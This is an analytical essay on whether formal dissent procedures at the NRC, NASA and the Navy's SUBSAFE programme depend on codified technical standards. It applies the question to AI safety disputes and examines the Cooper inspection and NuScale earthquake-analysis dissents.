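# Do formal dissent processes need a written technical standard to decide disputes?

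## What a dissent process does and where a written standard enters

A formal dissent process is a written procedure that lets staff contest a safety decision and entitles them to a reasoned answer. Several US federal agencies have one or something close to it. The State Department opened the first federal channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, according to *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of six agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the American nuclear industry, followed in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island meltdown. NASA added a process for resolving dissents after it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

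One explanation for why formal dissent processes work is that many engineering disputes have a written answer in a regulation, a design code or a physics textbook. If so, the processes should work poorly in fields where experts disagree about the hazard itself. The field people most often have in mind is the safety of advanced AI. Testing this explanation requires separating the several meanings of "dissent process" and "standard".

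### Four functions

A dissent process can do up to four things: give the dissenter a hearing with someone in authority, protect the dissenter from punishment, decide the dispute, and determine whether the contested action goes ahead in the meantime. Organisations can provide any one of these without the others, and often do.

Hearing a dissent demands the least of an agency. Through the State Department's Dissent Channel, a diplomat can write directly to the policy planning staff in the Secretary's office and normally gets a reply within 60 days, but nobody has to engage with the argument. POGO calls this a reporting mechanism, as distinct from a resolution mechanism, in which the agency investigates and reaches a conclusion. A pure reporting channel therefore falls short of the definition above, which requires a reasoned answer. POGO also found that resolution mechanisms exist mostly in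 agencies where the dissent is technical. This is weak evidence that technical disputes are easier to decide, because the sample is only six agencies. POGO's two main examples of resolution, the NRC and NASA, also built their processes after famous accidents, which gave them a separate reason to want disputes settled.

Whistleblower laws forbid reprisal against people who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, but they don't decide whether the discloser was right. The Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints, told POGO it was "untested" whether statute covers the use of a dissent channel, and a protected dissenter must still obey lawful orders, including the one in dispute. US law also covers government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features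 for a Centralized AGI Project*, a set of proposals for a hypothetical government programme to build human-level AI, points out that such a danger is difficult to prove when experts assess the risk differently. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. A court would then examine the grounds for the belief and would not have to settle the scientific question.

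An adjudicator, either a person or a panel, upholds or rejects the dissent. At the NRC, a panel of specialists reports to a senior manager, who rules. At NASA, the dispute moves up the management hierarchy, to the top if necessary. A ruling does not protect the dissenter. The NRC forbids reprisal, but every respondent in one survey of NRC dissenters reported at least some negative consequences, according to POGO.

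A dissent process also needs a default rule, which sets whether the contested action proceeds or holds while the dispute is unresolved. NASA lets a project manager "proceed at risk" in the meantime, as long as the next level of management knows. On a Toyota production line, the default is to hold. Anyone who suspects a fault can pull the Andon cord to stop the line, and only then does somebody work out whether the fault is real.

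How much a hold disrupts a project depends on how fast the adjudicator works. Until this year the NRC aimed to settle a differing professional opinion, its procedure for contesting a position the agency has already adopted, in 135 business days. In March the agency cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days, depending on safety significance, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Most project managers would resist a hold of three or four weeks less than one of six months.

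### What counts as a codified standard

A codified technical standard is a written requirement, fixed before the dispute, that is specific enough for a third party to check whether a design or action meets it. A policy that promises "adequate" safeguards is not specific enough. A numerical limit that managers write down during the dispute comes too late, and the losing side will suspect that they chose the number to get the result they wanted.

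Some requirements fall in between. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the NRC's criterion that a reactor design should show an expected frequency of large-scale core meltdown below 1 in 10,000 years. The number is definite, but observation can't practically confirm it, so an analyst has to model how pumps, valves and operators fail, and two competent analysts may build different models. A third party can easily check the arithmetic, but checking the inputs requires judgement. In the definition, then, "specific enough to check" is a matter of how much judgement the check requires, and checking a minimum thickness in millimetres requires much less than checking a meltdown frequency.

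### One weld, three disputes

Take an invented example: a steel pressure vessel, and a design code under which its main weld must be at least 6 millimetres thick.

An inspector measures a vessel's weld at 5 millimetres where the code requires 6, and objects to the vessel's release. This is a compliance dispute, a disagreement about whether a design or action meets an existing requirement. The adjudicator can send a second inspector to measure the weld, and doesn't need to know why the code committee chose 6 or how good the first inspector is. The two sides may honestly disagree about measurement error or which edition of the code applies, but about little else. The dispute changes if the manager concedes the measurement and asks for a waiver, a formal release from the requirement. NASA, for instance, insists on compliance unless the proper office grants relief, and it requires a rationale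 and a risk evaluation with each request. The measurement then no longer settles the dispute, because the question is now whether a 5-millimetre weld would hold.

Now suppose the weld measures a full 6 millimetres and an engineer still objects. She argues that the code committee had in mind vessels that operators pressurise a few times a year, but this one will go through a pressure cycle every hour, and metal fatigue will crack a weld that the code permits. She is raising an adequacy dispute, a disagreement about whether an existing requirement is strict enough or covers the case. Reading the code more closely will not settle it, but the code still helps because it gives both sides a number to argue about and a body of tests behind that number. Both sides accept that fatigue exists and that laboratories know how to measure it, but they disagree about the margin.

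In the last version, the weld meets the code, and nobody thinks the code is too lax for the failures it covers. The engineer believes that a new cleaning fluid will slowly react with the alloy and make the weld brittle after some years. No code mentions such a reaction, no vessel has used the fluid long enough to show it, and two other metallurgists think it cannot happen at these temperatures. This is a hazard dispute, a disagreement about whether a danger exists or how likely or severe it is. The adjudicator has competing expert opinions and no clause to judge them by. She might order an experiment, if one could be finished before she has to decide.

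Real disputes will not always fit just one of these categories. A code is too lax only if the danger it underrates is real, so most adequacy disputes include a hazard dispute. Dissenters also have a motive to present their dispute as a kind they can prove. An engineer who fears the cleaning fluid but cannot prove it is dangerous may look for a paperwork breach that she can prove, and her case will then look like a compliance dispute.

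### The claim

The strongest case for requiring a written standard begins with the adjudicator, who usually knows less about the contested detail than the people arguing over it. She can learn from a dissent only if well-founded objections reach her more often than ill-founded ones, or if she can tell them apart. A written standard helps with both. If it specifies a weld's thickness, the first measurement will expose a mistaken objection, and staff who know this will mostly not file one. Without a standard, a mistaken expert can write as fluent a memorandum as a correct one, with the same effort.

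A little probability makes this precise. Let *p* be the share of decisions that are in fact unsafe, *a* the chance that someone dissents from an unsafe decision, and *b* the chance that someone dissents from a safe one. After a dissent, the probability that the decision is unsafe is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

With made-up values of 5 per cent for *p*, 80 per cent for *a* and 5 per cent for *b*, a dissent raises the probability from 5 per cent to about 46 per cent, enough for a sensible manager to look again. If *b* is also 80 per cent, the probability stays at 5 per cent. Dissents become noise, meaning they carry so little information that the adjudicator has reason to ignore them, as *b* approaches *a* and she has no other way to sort them.

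A veto is the opposite failure, in which filing a dissent stops the decision regardless of the dissent's merit. The arithmetic does not produce a veto, because an uninformative dissent gives the adjudicator no reason to stop, so she should do whatever she would have done without it. The veto half of the claim therefore needs another premise, and two are plausible. The default rule may be to hold the decision until someone resolves the dispute, even though nobody can. Or the adjudicator may fear being blamed if she signs a decision overruling a written warning of catastrophe and the catastrophe happens.

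Practitioners recognise milder forms of both troubles. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a set of training slides from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, call them "churn". In one kind, managers have accepted a technical risk and the disagreement festers, but nobody files the formal dissent that would force a ruling. They describe this kind as the most common but give no counts. In another, the threat of filing a dissent delays the decision. NASA has many written requirements, so having written standards evidently does not prevent either trouble.

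### Two rival views

One rival view holds that a legitimate decider and a default rule are enough without a written standard. Staff and managers can accept a ruling on the cleaning fluid without a code if the adjudicator has the authority to end the matter, has no stake in the schedule and gives reasons. The process need not attract many weak objections, because dissenters who must sign a detailed argument and defend it before specialists risk their reputations if they are wrong. Hyde and colleagues expect a well-supported argument backed by data, which requires evidence but not a rule. The power to stop work need not become a veto if the hold is short. In Hastings-Woodhouse's hypothetical project, any member of the technical staff could halt the training of an AI model at once, but keeping it halted would take approval from progressively more senior people. She concedes that someone might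 use the power for sabotage under cover of a safety concern, and offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause and reviewers would have to answer quickly.

The weakness of this view is that a dispute can end without being decided correctly. A respected official who secretly decided by coin toss and then wrote a well-worded explanation would also end disputes.

The other rival view rejects the contrast the claim depends on. A committee of engineers chose the 6 millimetres after studying tests and burst vessels and debating, and they added a margin for what they did not know. The compliance check therefore relies on their earlier expert judgement. On this view, AI safety differs from pressure vessels in degree, because its experts have fewer accidents to study, newer tests and less agreement to write down.

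British offshore oil and gas gives this view some support, since the law there leaves much of the judgement to the operator. OGUK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) describes a goal-setting regime in which companies have to set out and justify their own basis for managing risks. Terry, describing a decision framework that the UK Offshore Operators Association developed for this regime, argues that prescriptive standards and goal setting can support each other. The current edition of the guidance, OEUK's *Guidance on Risk-Related Decision Making*, combines the application of good practice with a record of the key judgements. So a major-hazard industry can work with a mixture of standards and judgement. However, guidance of this kind doesn't show what happens to an engineer who thinks a judgement was wrong. A difference of degree can also still be decisive, if the judgements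 behind one code rest on a century of burst vessels and those behind another on a few years of laboratory tests.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct test would compare rulings on compliance and hazard disputes within one organisation, where the adjudicators and the culture stay the same. If the claim is true, adjudicators would uphold some dissents in compliance disputes and reject others, for reasons that survive later scrutiny. In hazard disputes, they would reject nearly every dissent, accept nearly every dissent, or side with whoever has the higher rank. Hazard rulings that later events supported more often than chance would be strong evidence against the claim.

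If a decider and a default rule are enough to settle disputes, two organisations equally short of written standards should fare differently when one has an independent adjudicator and a time limit and the other has neither. Cases in which a clear requirement existed but the process failed anyway, because the person deciding wanted to launch, would also support this view.

If the difference is one of degree, adjudicators' performance should decline gradually as the written material thins out, rather than drop sharply where the code ends. Adequacy disputes are the place to test this, since they lie in the middle of that range. The histories of the codes are also relevant, because a requirement that exists because somebody won a hazard dispute would show that the dispute was decided before the standard was written.

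Filing counts are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are easy to misread. Staff may rarely use a channel because they have given up on it or because they settle their disagreements informally; POGO heard both explanations from the current and former officials it interviewed. The disputes that staff do file are also a skewed sample. The NRC (2023) expects staff to talk informally before they submit a differing professional opinion, and they will usually settle a dispute at that stage if a measurement can resolve it. The formal record should therefore contain fewer easy compliance disputes than arise at work, though dissenters who present a concern about a hazard as a rule violation raise the number recorded.

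## What nuclear, naval and NASA procedures tell the adjudicator to decide

In their dissent procedures, the NRC and NASA tell the adjudicator whom to hear and how to explain the decision, but do not specify the grounds for it. Neither agency tells the adjudicator to uphold a dissent if the contested position breaks a written requirement and reject it otherwise, as it could if it expected every staff dispute to have a written answer. Written requirements matter much more in two related systems, NASA's rules on waivers and the US Navy's certification of submarines, where they mainly determine who has to persuade whom before work can go ahead.

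### Contesting an adopted position at the NRC

Almost any NRC employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion. The NRC defines this as a view that differs from an established technical, legal or policy position connected with the agency's mission, including positions on administrative matters. The dissenter therefore doesn't have to allege that anyone broke a rule. On the form, she identifies the position and the document that records it, explains her disagreement and its safety significance, says what she expects to happen if the agency keeps its position, and proposes alternatives. She also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. The NRC does not ask her to cite a regulation, so the engineer who fears the cleaning fluid could fill in the form as easily as the inspector who measured a thin weld.

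Under the July 2023 edition of the procedure, which predates this year's shorter deadlines, a programme manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement screen each filing for eligibility, not merit, within a target of ten business days. They turn away issues on which the agency has not yet taken a position, and issues it has already considered under the same process, unless the dissenter brings significant new information. The bar on repeats stops a persistent dissenter from refiling the same argument. The screeners also refer allegations of fraud or misconduct to the Inspector General and personnel complaints to the grievance procedures. So some accusations of rule-breaking, which a written rule might settle, leave the programme at this point.

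The programme manager may then spend up to ten more days trying to broker an informal agreement. If that fails, the NRC forms a panel, normally of three people, with one member from a list the dissenter can supply. The chair is a senior executive or senior-level adviser, usually from another office, and cannot be the dissenter's immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss. Members need the knowledge to evaluate the issue. The panel should exclude, "to the extent possible", anyone who helped to form the contested position.

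The panel first writes a short summary of the issues and gets the dissenter's agreement to it. The summary sets the scope of the review. If the dissenter thinks of a new issue later, she normally has to raise it in informal discussions or a new filing, unless the deciding official assigns it separately. The summary partly substitutes for a code clause, because it defines the question before anyone answers it.

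Members then examine records and interview anyone they think necessary. For a highly specialised issue, they can bring in outside experts, for example from a national laboratory, or consult a standing body such as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The only instruction on how to judge is that the review should be "thorough and impartial", which covers how to conduct the inquiry but not how to reach a conclusion. A thorough and impartial panel could ask whether the agency's position complies with the regulations, whether a competent expert could reasonably hold it, or whether it is the best available technical judgement. The choice of test can change the outcome of a hazard dispute. The agency's position on the cleaning fluid complies with every regulation, and two metallurgists hold it in good faith, so the dissenter loses under the first two tests. She might still win if the panel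 asked which view was more likely to be right.

The NRC also instructs the panel to disregard the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives, so the panel has to work from the argument and whatever evidence it can gather. This protects a junior engineer from being judged on her record instead of her argument. It also removes one way to tell strong objections from weak ones, which matters most when nobody can take a measurement.

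The panel is fairly independent, but its report is only advisory. The decision normally falls to the office director or regional administrator in charge of the office that produced the contested document, or to a deputy. This fits awkwardly with the view that a legitimate, disinterested decider can take the place of a written standard, because the official who decides heads the organisation whose work is in dispute. The official must state the decision and the reasons in enough detail for "an independent reader" to understand their basis, but this too is a requirement about explanation, and a bad decision with a clear rationale would meet it.

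The old target of 135 business days allowed ten days each for screening, informal resolution and forming the panel, 75 for the panel's report and 30 for the decision. More than half the time went to expert inquiry, which would make sense if the agency thought that looking up a clause would seldom settle the dispute.

Employees, but not contractors, have 15 business days to appeal. The appeal goes to the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's most senior staff official, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them. The appeal should focus on "perceived technical flaws in the DPO decision", which is the closest the NRC comes to naming a ground of review. Whoever hears the appeal can conduct the review in any manner and need not form a second panel. There is no further appeal.

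The contested position stands while the panel works, unless senior officials act early on a filing that appears to have immediate public health or safety significance. A dissenter who loses must still carry out the tasks that follow from the decision. The written procedure therefore does not give dissenters a veto in the sense defined earlier, though practice may differ.

### Contesting a draft

A different default rule applies to draft documents. NRC staff review and sign off on documents before a manager issues them, and under the non-concurrence process an author, contributor or reviewer can formally refuse to sign off. The case then goes to the senior executive above the manager who is due to sign the document (NRC, 2020). That executive, the approver, appoints a coordinator to gather views or also acts as coordinator. There is no panel. The dissenter gets a written evaluation with reasons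 only if she asks for one.

The approver must consider the objection but has no test for deciding whether it is right. The closest thing to a test is a description of what a dissenter would be agreeing to if she changed her mind and signed: that the technical content in her area is accurate, that the overall approach is appropriate, and that the document is consistent with the agency's programmes and policies. Somebody could check consistency with policy against a text, but accuracy and appropriateness are matters of expert judgement.

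The manager normally doesn't sign the document until the case is closed. In a "rare circumstance" the manager can sign earlier, after coordinating with the director of the Office of Enforcement. The NRC sets no time limit for the case. The schedule depends on the document's due date, but managers are supposed to move that date if a proper review needs longer, and they may not hold the dissenter responsible for the delay.

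The hold has neither a criterion nor a deadline, but it doesn't give the dissenter a veto, because it ends when the approver signs, whether or not the dissenter agrees. The final form has a box for an employee who "continued to non-concur", and the agency can issue the document over her objection. She can then file a differing professional opinion against the issued version. An organisation can evidently limit a hold without writing a technical standard, by giving someone the power to end it. However, a timid approver could still leave the document waiting.

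### What "adequate protection" adds

The NRC's dissent directives do not include a test for deciding disputes, but its adjudicators still work under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which requires the agency to find that a licensed plant will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define the phrase. The NRC specifies what it requires through detailed regulations and presumes that a plant that complies with them is adequately safe. But the commissioners can demand more if new information persuades them that the existing rules fall short.

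Two rulings by the federal appeals court in Washington shaped the standard. In 1987 the court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, although it may when it asks for safety beyond that level. In 1989 the court allowed the agency to judge adequacy case by case without adopting a fixed formula.

The presumption settles most compliance disputes, since a plant that breaks a regulation loses the benefit of it. It helps much less in an adequacy dispute, where the dissenter argues that compliance isn't enough. In a hazard dispute, the adjudicator has to decide whether the danger is likely and severe enough to make existing protection inadequate, and the statute sets no numerical threshold. The adequate protection standard still affects how people argue, because the cost of making a plant safer counts against the dissenter's case unless they show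 that adequate protection is at stake. However, the NRC does not instruct its dissent panels to apply the standard, and it would make no sense in a dispute over administrative support.

Regulations give definite answers to many questions and are backed by a broad legal duty that requires judgement. An engineer can file a dissent under either.

### Formal Dissent at NASA

NASA relies on its management hierarchy to decide dissents, whereas the NRC uses a panel. NASA's governance handbook (2020, last amended December 2023, printed expiry date January 2025) gives a team member three choices when a decision goes against her. She can agree with it, support it fully despite her doubts, or raise a Formal Dissent. A Formal Dissent is a serious objection to something that she judges "is not in the best interest of NASA" and is important enough for higher management to review. She must explicitly request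 the formal process.

The definition mentions no requirement and covers a wide range of subjects. Blythe writes in *A Look Under the Hood of NPR 7120.5D*, an article on NASA's 2007 rules for managing space projects, that unresolved issues can be programmatic or concern safety, engineering, acquisition or accounting. Training material from the same period, when NASA still called the process "Dissenting Opinion", lets the dissenter judge whether an issue is important enough. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's* discourages dissenters from filing over mere preferences, such as "I disagree but I can live with it."

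NASA judges a dissent by its argument instead of by a code. The handbook requires "a clear and sound rationale (not on vague or unyielding opposition)". This could screen out weak dissents, but it tests the quality of the reasoning, and a well-reasoned argument can still get the technical facts wrong. The handbook doesn't say who should reject dissents that fail this test, so presumably the first manager to hear the case does. The training material adds that the dissenter should be competent in the matter, which suggests that NASA gives some weight to her expertise, whereas an NRC panel has to ignore it.

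The two sides then write down together the facts they agree on, their positions, their reasons and their recommendations. NASA reports, without giving figures, that other programmes found this made disputes less personal and in many cases settled them before they went up the management chain. In the cleaning-fluid dispute, for example, both sides could sign a statement that the weld meets the code, that no vessel has used the fluid for long, and that nobody has tested the alloy in it at operating temperature. They would then disagree only about a single chemical reaction, and the manager might see that a test could resolve it. If no test were possible, she would still know that her decision depended on that reaction.

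The sides present the case jointly to the next level of management. A dispute between a project and its engineers goes up both chains of command at once. A dissenter unhappy with the process or the outcome can appeal level by level as far as the NASA Administrator, and the director of a NASA centre can ask for a faster hearing. An official who rejects a dissent while an appeal is pending has to explain the rejection to the dissenter and to the managers above. NASA gives no other rule for the decision. Each successive manager has more authority and a wider view of the agency, but probably knows less about a technical subject such as welding.

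NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007) says a dissent should be resolved before the project proceeds whenever possible, but a project manager can proceed at risk while it is pending, even when the dissenter holds one of the agency's independent technical posts. The same slides describe a separate emergency power. In an extreme case of "unacceptable risk to personnel, property, or mission success", the head of Safety and Mission Assurance, or a delegate, could suspend any operation, even if no code had been breached. Only that office holds the power, so an ordinary dissenter has to convince it before anything stops.

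### Who owns a requirement

Those independent posts are NASA's technical authorities, and they give written requirements most of their force. A technical authority is an engineer or office, independent of the project manager, that owns technical requirements and decides on exceptions. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* lists three kinds: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. The Administrator formally delegates this authority through senior officials, such as the chief engineer, to named individuals attached to each project. Blythe explains that NASA funds them separately from the projects, following a "golden rule" that projects don't check their own work.

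The arrangement resulted from the Columbia disaster. The board that investigated the shuttle's loss recommended an independent authority "responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them" (quoted in Hyde and colleagues). It said the authority should be funded directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board worried that a manager responsible for the launch date would also decide which safety requirements to relax to meet it.

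A technical authority's direction binds the project on the requirements that the authority owns. A project manager who wants to fly a part that breaks one of these requirements has to apply for a waiver. Under NASA's *Waiver FAQ's*, a 2007 guide to an earlier version of the project rules, she can respond to a refusal by accepting it, withdrawing the request or challenging the refusal through the dissent process. If she challenges it, she is the dissenter and the engineer is defending the existing position.

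Under this rule, what happens with the invented vessel depends largely on whether somebody wrote a requirement beforehand. If the weld is 5 millimetres, the manager needs permission, and the project has to comply with the requirement until she gets it. If the weld is 6 millimetres but the cleaning fluid is suspect, she needs no permission, so the worried engineer has to raise a Formal Dissent, and she can proceed at risk while it goes up the chain. This is true even if the second vessel is more dangerous and the experts are equally divided about both.

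This gives some support to the idea that formal dissent depends on written standards, but by a different mechanism from the one usually proposed. The requirement sets the default and puts the burden of persuasion on the manager, although the adjudicator can't use it to determine whether a 5-millimetre weld will hold. A rule with hardly any technical content could also set a default and assign the burden. NASA could, for instance, forbid any new cleaning fluid until a materials engineer outside the project approved it. NASA could write that rule knowing only that new fluids might be dangerous, without knowing which ones were.

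### How a waiver works

When everyone agrees that a project does not meet a written standard, the project can request a waiver. NASA expects these requests and treats adapting requirements to a particular project, which it calls tailoring, as a normal part of planning. The organisation that set a requirement normally decides whether to relax it, since it best understands why the requirement exists. The next level of management is also told of the request, because someone there may have relied on the requirement in a wider risk analysis that the project team doesn't know about. NASA's software rules, for example, require headquarters approval to tailor certain marked requirements.

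The applicant has to identify the requirement and its origin, explain why the project cannot or should not meet it, give a technical basis for the alternative, and assess the remaining risk. The technical authority judges this justification, but its approval takes effect only if a manager on the project side, at the same level or higher, accepts the risk. This makes the technical authority responsible for the technical case and the manager responsible for accepting the risk. The risk estimate is still a prediction, and experts can dispute it just as they dispute the cleaning fluid.

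NASA also distinguishes a waiver from an "exception", which gives a project permanent relief from a requirement that cannot apply to it. For example, a rule about crew seating cannot apply to an uncrewed satellite. The guide does not allow exceptions on the grounds that a requirement is "too hard, expensive, or time consuming". The answer was meant to be "insensitive to who made the determination", so the plan was to let the lowest practical level of technical authority grant exceptions. If it was unclear whether the requirement applied, or if granting the exception would add risk, the request might have to go through the more demanding waiver process.

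This passage comes closer than anything else in these procedures to the explanation under test. NASA planned to sort requests by how much the answer depended on the person giving it. Any qualified engineer could handle requests with a clear answer, and the rest went to the people who owned the requirement. NASA still treated questions of judgement as decidable, but it gave them to more senior people and asked for a fuller written case.

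### Submarines and objective quality evidence

Hyde and colleagues recall that the Columbia board wanted NASA to implement something like the US Navy's arrangements. They mention Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE together, but these are separate programmes. Naval Reactors is responsible for the nuclear propulsion of warships. SUBSAFE deals with a submarine's ability to keep the sea out and to surface if flooding starts. The Navy created SUBSAFE in 1963, after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard.

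SUBSAFE relies on written requirements more heavily than any of the dissent procedures. Before a submarine can dive without special restrictions, the Navy has to certify that the design, materials, workmanship and testing of its critical systems meet the programme's requirements. Certification depends on "objective quality evidence", meaning verifiable statements of fact about an item's quality, based on observations, measurements or tests. For the pressure vessel's weld, a certificate for the alloy, an X-ray and a signed test record would qualify, but the foreman's confidence in his best welder would not. If the records are missing, the Navy has no basis for certifying the weld, even if it has no defects.

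The burden of proof therefore lies with the people who want to put to sea. An inspector who finds a gap in the records doesn't have to show that the weld will fail. This makes compliance disputes easy to decide and reduces the influence of rank, because an admiral's opinion is no more acceptable as evidence than a welder's. But objective quality evidence shows that the yard built what the requirement describes, so it covers a hazard only if someone has already thought of it. Perfect records of the weld would not show whether the alloy could tolerate the cleaning fluid unless the requirements already called for that evidence.

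For disagreements of that kind, the board's 2003 report cites the practices of Naval Reactors. Leaders there encouraged minority opinions and bad news. If nobody offered a minority opinion, management had to examine the issue critically itself. Staff and contractors put technical recommendations into formal, peer-reviewed correspondence, which left a written record of the reasoning. The board described a management practice but gave no form, deadline or test for deciding whether the minority was right.

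NASA adopted only part of the naval model. Hyde and colleagues describe an early plan for technical "warrant holders" who would be independent of the projects' authority and funding. The agency later moved to a balance between project management, engineering and safety, close to what its Goddard centre already had.

### What the wording leaves open

Across the three organisations, codes matter most in the systems that decide whether work may proceed, and little in the procedures for dissent. This makes sense because a thin weld usually comes up in an inspection, a waiver request or a certification review before anyone needs to file a dissent. The formal dissent processes are open to disputes that those checks miss, and the NRC and NASA wrote their definitions broadly enough to include a danger that no code mentions. On paper, then, neither agency required a written technical standard to decide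 a dispute.

Adjudicators may behave very differently when the procedures give no criterion, though. NRC specialists spend their careers working with the regulations, and a panel of them may treat compliance as settling a dispute without being told to. The drafters may even have left the test out because they thought it obvious. NASA managers may decide a dissent by looking for the nearest requirement, or they may back the colleague they trust. If adjudicators at either agency turn every hazard dispute into a compliance check, the explanation under test could be right about practice even though the procedures give it little support.

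Much also depends on how people interpret a few vague phrases. The NRC keeps people who formed the contested position off the panel "to the extent possible", but in a small specialism it may not be possible to exclude many of them. A "rare circumstance" for signing a disputed draft could arise once a decade or once a month. At NASA, senior managers learn that a project is proceeding at risk, but the rule doesn't show whether any of them has ever objected. An NRC panel could satisfy the directive by redoing a disputed calculation from scratch or by merely confirming that the staff had used the customary method.

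## Cases in which a written requirement applied

A written requirement settled most of one staff dispute at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In another, both sides accepted the building code but still disagreed about whether a reactor building would survive an earthquake. At the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, managers overruled specialists even though a regulation supported the specialists' position. These cases are well documented because somebody published the file, leaked a report or investigated two crashes, so they can't show how often dissenters win.

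### Five violations at Cooper

In June 2017, NRC inspectors visited the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska to check how well its owner finds and fixes problems. Their report, dated 7 August, listed five violations. An NRC employee then filed a differing professional opinion arguing that the agency had been too strict, because the owner could not have violated requirements that did not exist.

The NRC formed a three-member panel, which reported on 13 April 2018. *Obstruction of Injustice* (Lochbaum, 2018), a commentary for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, discusses each finding in the panel's report. Someone had mailed Lochbaum a copy before the NRC made the report public.

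Two of the alleged violations fell under Criterion XVI, a quality-assurance rule that requires owners to identify faults promptly and correct them. In one, the panel found that the owner had identified the cause and acted to stop the fault recurring, as the rule requires. In the other, the inspectors had faulted the owner for not spotting adverse trends quickly enough, but the panel concluded that "monitoring for trends is not a requirement of Criterion XVI". It also found that the owner's slow evaluation of degraded components broke no requirement. The inspectors had cited the owner for not reporting a substantial safety hazard under one regulation. The panel suggested that the region consider retracting that violation because the owner had already reported the hazard under another regulation. It upheld the remaining violation, for poor monitoring of the emergency diesel generators.

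This outcome is close to what the explanation under test predicts. The panel upheld most of the dissent and rejected part of it without having to decide how safe Cooper was or how good an engineer the dissenter was. Lochbaum, who had no part in the inspection, could compare the panel's reasons with the regulation. Anyone who thinks the panel was wrong about trends can check the regulation for a clause it missed. The panel did not have to decide whether the rules should require monitoring, which is an adequacy dispute.

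The rules were also less clear than the panel's conclusions suggest. *Plans for Addressing Recommendations from Differing Professional Opinion DPO-2017-010* (Nieh, 2019) describes how the NRC's reactor office planned to respond to the panel's recommendations. The panel recommended asking the agency's lawyers whether everything in an owner's corrective action programme counts as a regulatory requirement. It also recommended clearer guidance on trends, on what makes a safety hazard "substantial", and on what the regulations require when an owner judges whether a degraded component still works. On that last subject, the NRC was already planning to remove passages from its inspection manual that regulatory requirements did not support, so some inspectors may have been treating guidance as law.

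The case was slow for one that depended mainly on reading rules. The employee probably filed before the end of 2017, since the case number is DPO-2017-010. As of 8 August 2018, Lochbaum could find no sign that the regional office had withdrawn or defended the disputed violations. The NRC assigned the follow-up work on 22 March 2019, which would be at least 14 months after the filing. The plans Nieh describes concern future guidance and do not mention withdrawing a violation.

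### NuScale: how much wall to average

John Ma, a structural engineer with more than 47 years at the NRC, contested the agency's approval of the reactor building for NuScale, the first small modular reactor it had reviewed. He had already refused to concur while the agency was drafting the approval, and managers had dismissed his objection. In September 2020 he filed a differing professional opinion, which is the first document in the NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2020-004*. He argued that the building was probably unsafe even in the earthquake it was designed for, and that nobody had shown it would survive a stronger one.

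An NRC regulation requires buildings that matter to safety to withstand earthquakes without losing their function. NuScale used ACI 349-06, the American Concrete Institute's code for nuclear structures, for the strength of the concrete. To check a wall, engineers split a computer model of it into small patches called finite elements and calculate the force an earthquake would put on each. They then divide that force by the patch's strength under the code. A result above 1 means the patch is overloaded.

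Ma's main example was element 4942. In the model, it carried a shear force of 3,791 kips (thousands of pounds), 3.2 times its strength of 1,184 kips. He wrote that NuScale had lowered this ratio by averaging the force over ten elements, without changing the design. If the ten were equal in size and strength, the average would be within the limit as long as the other nine carried no more than about 76 per cent of their strength. But the average describes the wall only if the overloaded element can pass its excess force to its neighbours before it breaks.

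Ma thought nobody could assume that. He argued that because concrete is brittle, NuScale should have run a further analysis of how the wall behaves once parts of it begin to yield. He called this "a structural analysis issue not a judgment issue".

The code could not settle the disagreement because it had no provision on averaging. For the invented weld, the equivalent would be a code that required 6 millimetres without specifying whether every point had to reach 6 or only the average, or over what length to average. Both sides could accept the code, the model and the 3,791 kips and still disagree about whether the wall complied.

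The NRC's panel reported in April 2021 that the design met the applicable regulations and that the overstressed elements raised no safety issue. The director of the reactor office agreed a month later. Ma appealed in June to the Executive Director for Operations, who assigned the review to a team of five: a deputy executive director, a technical assistant, a lawyer, and one specialist each from the research and reactor offices.

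The appeal decision, issued in February 2022, upheld part of the dissent, but on narrower grounds than Ma had argued (Dorman, 2022, *NuScale DPO submitted response to DPO appeal decision*). The review team explained that the strength equations in concrete codes come from experiments and best describe how a whole component behaves, while modern software calculates stresses in much finer detail, and not every code has been updated to account for this. The team therefore considered averaging generally acceptable, but wanted engineers to use it with caution because no universal guidance exists. It said that where a code gives no guidance, the NRC should document well why it accepts the method. In this case the staff had written little more than that considering neighbouring elements was "a realistic engineering practice".

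Dorman told the reactor office to document its evaluation, correct its safety report if necessary, and check whether the design approval it had issued in September 2020 was affected. The review team said it had reached no conclusion on adequate protection, the NRC's statutory test of safety. Ma had asked whether the wall would hold and was told that the staff had not explained well enough why they thought it would.

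The team found one nuclear code that allows averaging, a specification for steel structures, but it limits averaging to twice the thickness of the section. NuScale had averaged over about four times the thickness in places, and over the full available length of the wall for the kind of shear Ma cited. Ma replied that a rule for steel could not justify this, and that if ductile steel is allowed only twice the thickness, brittle concrete should hardly be allowed four times.

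In May 2022, the NRC's reactor office agreed in *Responses to Submitter's Comments in February 14, 2022, Letter* that the steel specification did not apply. The specification's averaging clause covers only walls made of plain concrete sandwiched between steel plates. But the staff reached the opposite conclusion to Ma's. They said that reinforced concrete is more ductile than those walls and can spread loads over the longer distances that NuScale used. They described averaging as normal professional practice and said that engineers are expected to use judgement in interpreting a model's results.

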